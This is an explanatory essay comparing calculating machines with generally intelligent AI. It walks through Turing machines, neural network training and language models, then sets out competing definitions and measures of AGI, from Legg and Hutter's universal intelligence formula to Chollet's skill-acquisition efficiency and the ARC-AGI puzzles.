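# Calculating Machines and General Intelligence: Whether They Differ, and What Makes an AI an Assistant or a Replacement

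## What it means for a machine only to calculate

A calculating machine, such as an abacus, a pocket calculator or a laptop, follows definite steps to produce an output from an input. This process is called computation, or calculation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that is competent at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, usually measured against a human. The two seem very different. A pocket calculator is better than any human at arithmetic, yet nobody calls it intelligent, while some researchers think AGI already exists in today's chatbots.

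Yet the most capable AI systems also only calculate. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*), and they ran on digital computers, which can only calculate. Verdicchio, in *Marking the lines of Artificial Intelligence*, finds one pattern from the abacus to current AI: someone encodes a task as numbers, the machine changes the numbers by fixed operations, and someone decodes the result. Sorting a list of names and simulating a conversation both fit this pattern. Because every digital machine only calculates, that description cannot by itself distinguish a calculator from an intelligent machine.

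A machine that only calculates can't be identified by its level of skill either. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, propose grading AI systems by how well they perform against skilled adults, with the top grade for systems that outperform every human. A calculator would easily earn that grade at arithmetic, but they classify calculator software as "Level 0: No AI". Most people would surely agree with that classification, but it can't be based on performance.

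### Following rules on symbols

The standard account of computation comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Turing began with a person calculating on paper (a "computer" was then someone employed to do sums). He assumed that this person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and has only a limited number of distinct states of mind. The symbols in view and the current state of mind together determine the next step, which may be to change a symbol, look at a nearby square of the paper, or enter another state of mind. A machine can do the same with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, a finite list of internal states, and a table of rules. For each state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state.

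Addition takes very little. In a worked example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, a row of n + 1 ones stands for the number n, so four ones stand for 3 and five ones stand for 4. To add them, the machine starts at the left end of the tape 1111011111, where the 0 separates the two numbers. Six rules do the whole sum:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
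|---|---|---|
| 1 | (never happens) | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
| 2 | write 1, move right, go to state 3 | leave it, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | leave it, move right, go to state 4 | leave it, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | (never happens) | write 0, move right, stop |

The head erases the leftmost 1, moves right to the gap, fills it with a 1, then moves back and erases one more. This leaves eight ones in an unbroken row, which represent 7 in this notation. No rule in the table refers to a number or a sum. The eight ones mean 7 only because a person interprets them that way or people have agreed on a convention.

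Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that machines of this type, given unlimited tape and time, can compute whatever any definite procedure can compute. The thesis does not cover how fast they do so or by what method. A modern data centre is far faster than the toy above and runs much more elaborate rules, but if the thesis is right, a machine with a tape and a rule table could eventually compute anything the data centre can.

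### Where the rules come from

Machines differ a great deal in how they get their rules. The manufacturer of a pocket calculator fixes its rules in advance and the owner supplies only the numbers, so no sequence of key presses will make it sort a list of names.

Turing found a way round that limit in the same work of 1936. A rule table is a string of symbols, and he showed how to turn any such table into a single whole number. (A small machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately becomes 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.) A tape can therefore hold the description of another machine, and Turing designed a universal machine that reads such a description and computes whatever the described machine would. An ordinary computer works on this principle, with a program as the description and a finite memory as the tape. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) concluded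 that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each computing job, since one machine with a suitable program can do them all.

A universal machine, in Turing's sense, can run any program, but somebody has to supply the program first, so universality alone does not make a machine generally intelligent. A laptop with an empty disk is universal, but it can't do anything useful until someone installs software.

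A neural network gets its rules from examples. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a neuron has the job of detecting whether two digits, added together, produce a carry. Give both inputs a weight of 1 and set the threshold at 10. For the digits 7 and 5 the total is

7 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 12

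which reaches the threshold, so the neuron outputs 1, meaning "carry". For 3 and 4 the total is 7 and the output is 0.

Here a person chose the weights, but a simple training rule can also find them from examples. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 and 1. The digits 7 and 5 give 3.5 + 5 = 8.5, so the neuron outputs 0 when it should output 1. When the output is too low, the rule raises each weight by a tenth of its input. The weights become 1.2 and 1.5, and the same digits now give 8.4 + 7.5 = 15.9, which is high enough. But 4 and 5 now give 4.8 + 7.5 = 12.3, which produces a carry where there should be none. The rule therefore lowers each weight by a tenth of its input, to 0.8 and 1.0. Both pairs now come out right, at 10.6 and 8.2, but 9 and 1 still fails. With smaller steps and enough examples, the weights reach a range where every pair of digits comes out right (1.05 each would do), without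 a programmer having to find that range.

Large networks connect many such units in layers, usually with a smoother cutoff than a simple threshold, and training adjusts all the weights together. Bengio and colleagues explain that in a network that processes images, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The network is normally a program on an ordinary computer, so Turing's account of computation applies to it as it does to any other program.

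Turing noted in 1950 that a learning machine looks paradoxical, because if a machine's rules fully describe what it will do, learning should not be able to change them. He answered that learning changes only rules of a humbler kind. In the carry example, the procedure "multiply, add, compare, then adjust by a tenth" stays the same throughout, and only the weights change. He also expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, whereas someone programming a calculation aims to know the machine's state at every moment. Intelligent behaviour, he suggested, is probably a slight "departure from the completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation". This makes most sense as meaning that nobody planned the steps one by one, since every step is still fixed and the machine is still computing. As a result, Turing noted, a learned process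 is not completely certain to give the right result.

### How a language model works

Most of the current debate about AGI concerns language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further. Developers collect a huge body of text, cut it into pieces that are each a word or part of a word, and assign each piece a number. The network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece. Training compares this output with the piece that actually came next and adjusts the network's weights to make that piece a little more probable. Developers repeat this step over an immense number of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

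The resulting model continues text fluently but does not yet follow instructions well, so developers train it further on selected examples of good answers and with rewards. The rewards can depend on which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on whether answers pass an automatic check for correctness.

A finished model's weights normally stay the same when someone uses it. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, the software picks one, and the model runs again with that piece added. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) describes this loop in much the same terms. The choice is usually partly random by design, so the same question can get different answers. Developers have trained many recent models to write out intermediate steps before the answer, and this "chain of thought" lets a model use more computation on a harder problem.

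A model by itself only outputs text. The software around it, called the harness (or scaffolding), feeds it inputs, stores its memory and carries out its actions. If the model outputs a command to open a web page, the harness opens the page and adds the contents to the model's next input. An AI system that books a flight consists of a text predictor and ordinary software running together in a loop.

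### Narrow or general, weak or strong

"Narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks an AI can handle. The Santa Fe Institute's *Narrow AI & General AI*, a page from an online course, defines a narrow AI as one that solves a single discrete task and is not expected to solve even a similar one. Its examples are chess programs and GPS navigation. A general AI would handle new and unfamiliar tasks by extending what it already knows.

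In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" for two claims about computers and minds. Weak AI is the claim that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program "really is a mind", one that literally understands. Searle accepted the weak claim but argued against the strong one, holding that a programmed computer, like an adding machine, understands nothing.

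Later writers often treat the distinction between weak and strong AI as the same as the one between narrow and general AI. Anthony Aguirre's table of AI types, in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, lists "Weak AI" as a related term for narrow AI and uses "AGI [weak]" for a general system of about average human ability. Searle meant neither of these. Rehak notes that people mix up the terms, but then uses "weak AI" to mean narrow systems and "strong AI" to mean general ones, and includes consciousness and emotions among the features of general systems. By that definition, a language model without feelings is narrow however many tasks it can do, so the definition alone settles whether it is general.

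Verdicchio distinguishes between two pairs of terms. Narrow and general refer to how many tasks a system can do, while weak and strong refer to whether there is any experience behind the performance. A machine might do everything a person can do and have no mind, while an animal that felt pain but could do only three things would be narrow and have a mind. Verdicchio adds that the pairs are not entirely independent, citing the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that only a conscious being can acquire the common sense that general ability requires. Dreyfus may be right, but his claim is about how the world works and is open to argument and evidence. Someone who uses one word for both general ability and consciousness can't state it.

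### Competence, generality and autonomy

AI systems differ in competence and autonomy as well as range. Competence is how well a system does a given task, and a pocket calculator is extremely competent at arithmetic. Generality, or range, is how many kinds of task a system can do to a given standard. A chatbot that drafts letters, translates menus and explains tax forms is fairly general, even if a professional would do each task better. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out steps without a person deciding each one. A robot vacuum cleaner is more autonomous than the calculator or the chatbot because it finds its own way round the furniture, but it is neither general nor especially good at cleaning.

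These properties are independent only in the sense that one can be high while the others are low, as the examples show. In practice, increasing one may well increase another. For instance, a system that can handle unfamiliar situations needs less supervision. Aguirre reserves the term AGI for systems in which all three are high.

Rehak points out that engineers originally called a machine autonomous if it had some flexibility about means, while people still set the goals, and he thinks this is still true of every AI system. He is plainly right about the vacuum cleaner, but it is less clear that he is right about learned systems. Developers choose the examples and the rewards, but they don't write the rule that comes out of training, and Turing's remark about the ignorant teacher applies to them. They would have to find out whether such a system pursues just what they had in mind.

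### A separate question about work

What kind of machine something is and how it affects people's work are separate questions. A complement is a machine whose use makes a person's remaining work more valuable. A substitute does work in place of a person, at someone's direction. A rival acts on its own goals, which can conflict with people's.

The same machine can complement one person and substitute for another. A calculator complements an engineer, whose judgement about which sums to do becomes more valuable when the sums take little effort, but it substitutes for a clerk whose whole job was doing them. It can't be a rival to either because it has no goals. If the clerk is dismissed, the conflict is between the clerk and the employer. A rival would itself be a party to a conflict, whether or not it took anyone's job.

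The calculator also shows that a machine can replace human work without anyone thinking it intelligent. A machine could also be intelligent without replacing human work, but some definitions of AGI leave little room for this. OpenAI's charter, as Morris and colleagues quote it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which combines competence, generality, autonomy and economic value in a single test. Morris and colleagues object that this definition seems to require putting a system to use before anyone can tell whether it is AGI. They would ask only whether a system could do the work, since law, ethics or social resistance may keep a capable system from doing it.

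## The view that the difference is breadth of ability

The simplest answer is that calculators and generally intelligent machines differ only in degree. Both just compute, but a calculator does one kind of task and a general system does a great many, most of them reasonably well. If that is the whole difference, a narrow machine would become a general one by gaining enough range and depth.

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at UC San Diego (2026) use this idea in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, to argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and then separate breadth from depth. Breadth is ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning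 and creative work. Depth is strong performance within those domains. Humans are their standard example of general intelligence. A pocket calculator has plenty of depth in their terms but almost no breadth, so it lacks general intelligence "despite superhuman ability at calculations" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, 2026).

### The evidence from behaviour

Erika Johnson, who wrote an account of the commentary for the university, lists four things that Chen and colleagues do not require of a general intelligence:

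- perfection, since experts have gaps even in their own subjects
- universal mastery, since nobody can do every cognitive task
- a human way of thinking, since the brain may be only one possible design
- superintelligence, meaning abilities beyond any human's

No person has ever been perfect, mastered everything or been superintelligent, so it would be a double standard to require any of these of a machine. That argument doesn't apply to requiring a machine to think the way humans do, because people meet that requirement. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, objects that how a system produces its answers is relevant to whether they are a sign of intelligence.

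Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several domains, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans have ever done. They think the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that this is enough for general intelligence. Johnson mentions one direct experiment, from March 2025, in which another group at the university found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans.

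They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too, because people also judge each other's intelligence by behaviour, usually on weaker evidence.

Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks the definition shifts during the argument. It starts with the tasks that humans can do, but when critics point out that some of those tasks involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues call the objection an anthropocentric bias. Story seems right that this is inconsistent. They could repair the argument by saying that "cognitive" tasks never included motor control, but then a lot depends on which tasks count as cognitive, which the definition doesn't settle.

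### One number for every agent

The most precise version of the view is nearly twenty years older. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI, reduced them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula.

An environment, in their sense, is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees how they land, and keeps the coins if the guess was right. Arithmetic fits the same pattern, with a sum as the observation, an answer as the action, and a reward for the right answer. Rewards take the place of instructions, because Legg and Hutter didn't want to assume that every agent understands language. The formula is

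Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

and its symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
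- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. Some weighting is unavoidable because a plain average over infinitely many environments is impossible. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

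Specialised machines do badly on this measure, however good they are at their one task. Legg and Hutter discuss Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess has a small weight because it is a complex environment, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. They rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

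### A worked case with three environments

Suppose only three environments exist: doing sums, escaping a maze, and holding a conversation. Their complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A calculator scores 1 at sums and 0 at the other two, while a generalist scores 0.6 at all three.

Calculator: 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.5

Generalist: 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.525

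The generalist scores only slightly higher. The table shows what happens if sums are not the simplest environment and swap weights with the maze or the conversation. It also includes a slightly weaker generalist, which scores 0.55 in every environment.

| Weight given to sums | Calculator | Generalist (0.6) | Weaker generalist (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.481 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.481 |
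| 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.525 | 0.481 |

The generalists' totals stay the same because each of them does equally well everywhere. The calculator's total falls by three quarters, although the calculator hasn't changed. Its total is higher than the weaker generalist's in the top row and lower in the other two. So the weights can decide the ranking, at least when the totals are close.

In the full measure, the weights depend on the choice of a "reference machine", the computer on which program lengths are measured. On a computer with arithmetic built in, the program that describes a world of sums is very short, so its weight is large. A program of fixed length can translate from one universal machine to another, so changing machines can add at most that many bits to any environment's complexity. But even a 10-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledge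 that a new reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine is simple, but they say that nobody has found an elegant solution.

The toy case makes the calculator look better than the full measure would. Sums would normally carry less than half the weight, and the calculator could fail in infinitely many other environments. The weights still have to be justified, however. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

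It is also hard to build a usable test from this definition because no program can compute K exactly, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter had suggested testing agents in randomly generated environments. They also defended having a definition that nobody can apply exactly, arguing that if a fixed set of tests defined intelligence, someone could build a machine to pass just those tests.

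### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take their list of tasks from human psychology instead. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of research on which test scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad abilities from it and give each one 10% of the total, so that a score of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

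| Ability (each out of 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving novel problems) | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage (learning new information and keeping it) | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
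| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A calculator would score at most 3% on this scale, because arithmetic is worth 2 points within mathematics and quick sums are worth 1 point within speed. It would probably score less, since some of the arithmetic questions are word problems, which a calculator can't read.

The scores are less exact than they look because people do the grading by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks and give examples, but they still expect different graders to reach different totals. The scores also cover only those two models, so they can't settle an argument about a system released in 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) objects that existing tests, including this one, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

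GPT-5's profile also weakens one of Chen and colleagues' arguments. They say that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we now have for language models. That is true, but people have a good reason to do so. As Legg and Hutter explain, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern Charles Spearman called the "g-factor". Someone who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly also remember what happened yesterday, so there is no need to test their memory. GPT-5, however, scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics and 0 out of 10 in storing new memories. Asking for more evidence from a machine than from a person therefore isn't necessarily a double standard.

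### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues, who class calculator software as "No AI", rate systems on a grid of performance and generality instead of adding up a single score. Above Level 0, an "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th (a later version of the paper renames this level "Exceptional"). A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow column, for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general column, for a wide range of non-physical tasks.

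*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints many of the entries. The spelling and grammar checker Grammarly is Expert Narrow AI, while Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are Virtuoso Narrow AI. The 2023 version of ChatGPT is only Emerging AGI, so it ranks far below Deep Blue on performance but is in the general column. No system had then reached Competent AGI, which requires performing most tasks as well as the median skilled person. Chen and colleagues (2026) would put the best models much higher.

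The grid rates performance and range separately, so it shows that ChatGPT is weaker than Deep Blue but has a wider range, which a single total would hide. Neither range nor performance can explain why the calculator is at Level 0. Deep Blue is also narrow and also follows rules that people wrote, yet it counts as AI. Morris and colleagues must be relying on some further idea of what deserves the name "AI", or just on custom. This barely weakens the breadth view, since Deep Blue and the calculator are both in the narrow column, and their narrowness is what separates them from a general system.

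The use of only two columns is a bigger problem, because range comes in degrees. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* adds a "Broad" column between narrow and general, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five grades of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the levels instead, arguing that someone still has to specify how percentiles on particular tests translate into a level, and that the choice of tests remains tied to Google DeepMind, the company behind the framework.

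### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% on their scale while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, and they warn that a kind of amnesia would severely limit such a system. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts hold it back, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) show in *On the Measure of a Model* that averages hide other differences too. They want to drop the word "intelligence" and measure only generality, starting from a system's expected performance over a range of tasks. But two systems can have the same average when one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on easy ones. They therefore also measure how widely a system's successes are spread along a scale of difficulty, and define generality as 1 divided by that spread.

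Suppose two systems attempt six tasks with difficulties from 1 to 6. One solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, and the other solves tasks 1, 4 and 6, so both succeed half the time. For tasks 1, 2 and 3, the average difficulty is 2, the squared distances from it add up to 2, and the spread is the square root of that, about 1.4. For tasks 1, 4 and 6, the spread is about 3.6. Generality is one divided by the spread, so the figures are about 0.7 and 0.3. This matches the intuition that a system with a clean cut-off is easier to rely on than one with scattered successes. However, a machine that solved only task 1 would have no spread and therefore infinite generality, so the figure only makes sense for comparing systems with similar averages.

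Another remedy is to score a system by its worst result. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each family of abilities by the system's lowest result on any set of tests in that family, and a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family. In the case with three environments, taking the minimum gives the calculator 0 and the generalist 0.6, whatever the weights. The choice of what goes on the list now matters much more, because a single zero is enough to fail a system, as it would fail every human if the list included echolocation.

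The human case also suggests that a system can score zero on some abilities and still be generally intelligent. A person who is both deaf and blind would lose at least 20 points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, but nobody should conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have trouble forming new memories, and doesn't think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. That seems right, so requiring a score of 100% is too strict a test of whether a system is generally intelligent at all. The missing ability can still matter a great deal in practice, since someone who forgets each day's work by the next morning can't do most jobs.

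It is also unclear whether the zero should go to the model alone or to the model with its harness. A harness can save notes and feed them back to the model, or look up facts that the model recalls unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that very long inputs are an expensive and inefficient substitute for memory, and that they fail on tasks needing days or weeks of accumulated context. But people also keep diaries and look things up. If general intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, the model and its harness should be tested together to find out whether the notes work well enough.

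### If the threshold is vague

Chen and colleagues accept that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. The distinction can still be real. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, even though no exact number of hairs separates the two groups. Similarly, a calculator can clearly lack general intelligence even if nobody can name the point at which a machine would acquire it.

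Vagueness does limit what the clear cases can prove. They show that humans have general intelligence and calculators don't, but they don't settle whether a system has it if it does better than most experts at mathematics and can't remember last week. Chen and colleagues could agree with Hendrycks and colleagues about every test result for such a system and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, because they draw the line in different places. A law or contract that depends on whether a system is AGI has to stipulate a cut-off, which may have little to do with intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and they object that the iPhone also earns billions.

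Two systems can be compared exactly even when the threshold is vague. If the generalist in the worked case can use a calculator, which a harness can easily provide, its scores become 1, 0.6 and 0.6. It then equals the calculator at sums and beats it at the other two tasks, so its weighted score is higher for any set of positive weights. A language model with access to a calculator is therefore more general than the calculator alone, whichever reference machine is chosen.

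The same example is also a problem for the breadth view, because the generalist gained depth by using a narrow tool. Someone could keep adding tools, such as a route planner, a chess program and a translator, until the collection covered every task on a list. Legg and Hutter worry that a machine of this kind, built from separate routines for number sequences, shape puzzles and verbal analogies, might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else.

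Their own measure deals with this better than a fixed list does, because an agent isn't told which environment it is in. It has to work that out from what it observes and which actions bring rewards, so even a machine with a tool for every task needs a way to find out which one to use. When none of its tools fits a task, it can score well only by learning.

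## The view that the difference is learning new tasks

Suppose engineers build a machine with a thousand programs, each for a different office task, and one more that picks which program to run. The machine does every task better than most office workers. Then the tax authority issues a new form. The workers read it and carry on, but the machine can't handle it until an engineer rewrites one of the programs.

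On the breadth view, this machine has lost a thousandth of its range. Others would say that it never had general intelligence, because all its range came from engineers who understood the tasks. Adding a program for the new form doesn't change that, since there will be another new form next year. To them, general intelligence is the ability to acquire skills that nobody prepared the system for, and a system with only fixed skills is narrow however many it has.

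The view also explains why skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but poor evidence in machines. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, using abilities that also apply to many other tasks, whereas a chess program may have got its skill from its programmers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) uses this point to defend critics who say "that's not thinking" each time a machine masters something new. People often accuse these critics of changing their standards. Chollet replies that the intelligence was in the researchers who worked out how to build the chess program, not in the program they produced.

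### Equal skill and unequal intelligence

Suppose two systems add three-digit numbers without error. One looks up each answer in a table with a million entries, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. The other started out unable to add and worked out from fifty examples how to go column by column and carry. They are equally skilled at three-digit sums, but only the second can add four-digit numbers, because it can apply the same rule and the first has no entries for them. If the sums switch to base eight, where 7 + 1 is written 10, the second system could work out the new carrying rule from a few more examples, while someone would have to add another 262,144 entries to the first system's table.

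Chollet gives the example of a table that stores situations with good responses and answers a new situation with the response to the most similar stored one. With enough data, such a table could master any video game while barely generalizing. He concludes that developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. One real case he cites is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

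He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. Schematically, each task contributes

(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence. Chollet weights this by how valuable the task is and averages over all the tasks in the range. He measures everything except skill by the length of programs, much as Legg and Hutter measure complexity. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough.

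- Priors are the fraction of S that the system already contains before it starts learning.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning, also as a fraction of S. If the system fails to absorb something and needs to see it again, it counts again.
- Generalization difficulty is the fraction of S that is still missing when someone has both the initial system and the shortest program that would have been perfect in practice sessions.

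The third of these is the least intuitive, and Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also labeled "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. The simplest rule that fits past data therefore isn't always the best one for new data, which is in some tension with the trust in simple explanations behind Legg and Hutter's weights.

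With invented numbers, three systems that reach the same skill of 1 on the same task could come out like this:

| System | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed in advance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

A pocket calculator doing addition belongs in the top row. It contains the whole solution from the start, so it has nothing left to generalize and scores zero, however good its answers are.

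Chollet doesn't claim that this is the one true definition, only that it is useful for building and testing AI. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether learning efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Knowledge counts against a system in Chollet's formula. That makes sense for comparing learners, but a patient choosing a surgeon should prefer the one who already knows how to operate.

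### The same verdicts by different criteria

Chen and colleagues allow a system to count as generally intelligent however it acquired its abilities. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus (2026) replied in *Nature* and published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with high scores on known tests. Developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on synthetic data that closely resembles them. As an example of the problem, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests they probably weren't using that information when they had it. The models also became unstable when the cases changed slightly.

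Marcus and colleagues also object to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and could then do it with photographs they had never seen. Marcus and colleagues deny that this shows abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the trained context. Chollet would call it "local generalization", which means handling new examples of a familiar task.

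Their most direct evidence about language models comes from a 2025 experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. People and models often reached the same classifications but used different criteria. When the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgement, citing uncertainty, a lack of corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to give confident classifications in the same cases, even when told explicitly that the evidence was uncertain.

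This is a good reason not to assume that matching verdicts come from the same judgement. It is weaker evidence against behavioural tests in general, because overconfidence is also behaviour, and a test that scored confidence as well as verdicts would have detected it. Using different criteria doesn't show that a system can't learn either, but it suggests looking for failures in new cases where the two sets of criteria would give different verdicts, such as an unknown news site that reads like a reputable one.

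### Who does the adapting

Deep Blue could not have coped with a change in the rules of chess, which suggests another way to distinguish narrow systems from general ones. A system is narrow to the extent that it relies on its engineers to adapt it when circumstances change.

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Boris Kriuk (2026) builds on this idea to propose a stage between narrow and general AI. He counts a learning system's "hyperparameters", the settings that people choose because training doesn't find them. In the earlier example of the neuron that learned when to carry, the step size of a tenth was a hyperparameter. He estimates that a typical applied project has at least fifty, including the type of network, the number of layers and the training schedule. A fully adaptive system would have none and still perform competitively on a wide variety of tasks. Kriuk says no such system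 exists yet.

He thinks that large models do extremely well on coverage, his first requirement for general intelligence. They do less well on adapting without human help, because people still write the prompts, choose what data to retrieve and set up further training. They do worst at changing their own structure. A language model does not turn itself into a decision tree, even when a simple one would solve the problem better.

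Kriuk's question seems better than his way of counting the answer. A prompt can simply state what somebody wants, and a new employee needs to be told that too. People don't choose the structure of their brains either, and an accountant can follow a decision tree on paper without being one. A language model with the right harness can likewise write a decision tree as a program and run it. Help should count when the helper has to solve part of the task. A manager who says "use the new form from now on" leaves the employee to work out how to adapt, while an engineer who studies the form and writes a program for it has already done that work for the machine.

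### Puzzles that nobody has practised

Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 cells by 30. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grids might show green outlines, some closed and some with a gap. The second grids show the same outlines, with only the closed ones filled in yellow. Most people would see what to do with a new grid straight away.

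The puzzles use no words and require only the knowledge of the world that Chollet thinks humans are born with, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first version of ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, with rules applied one after another. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds.

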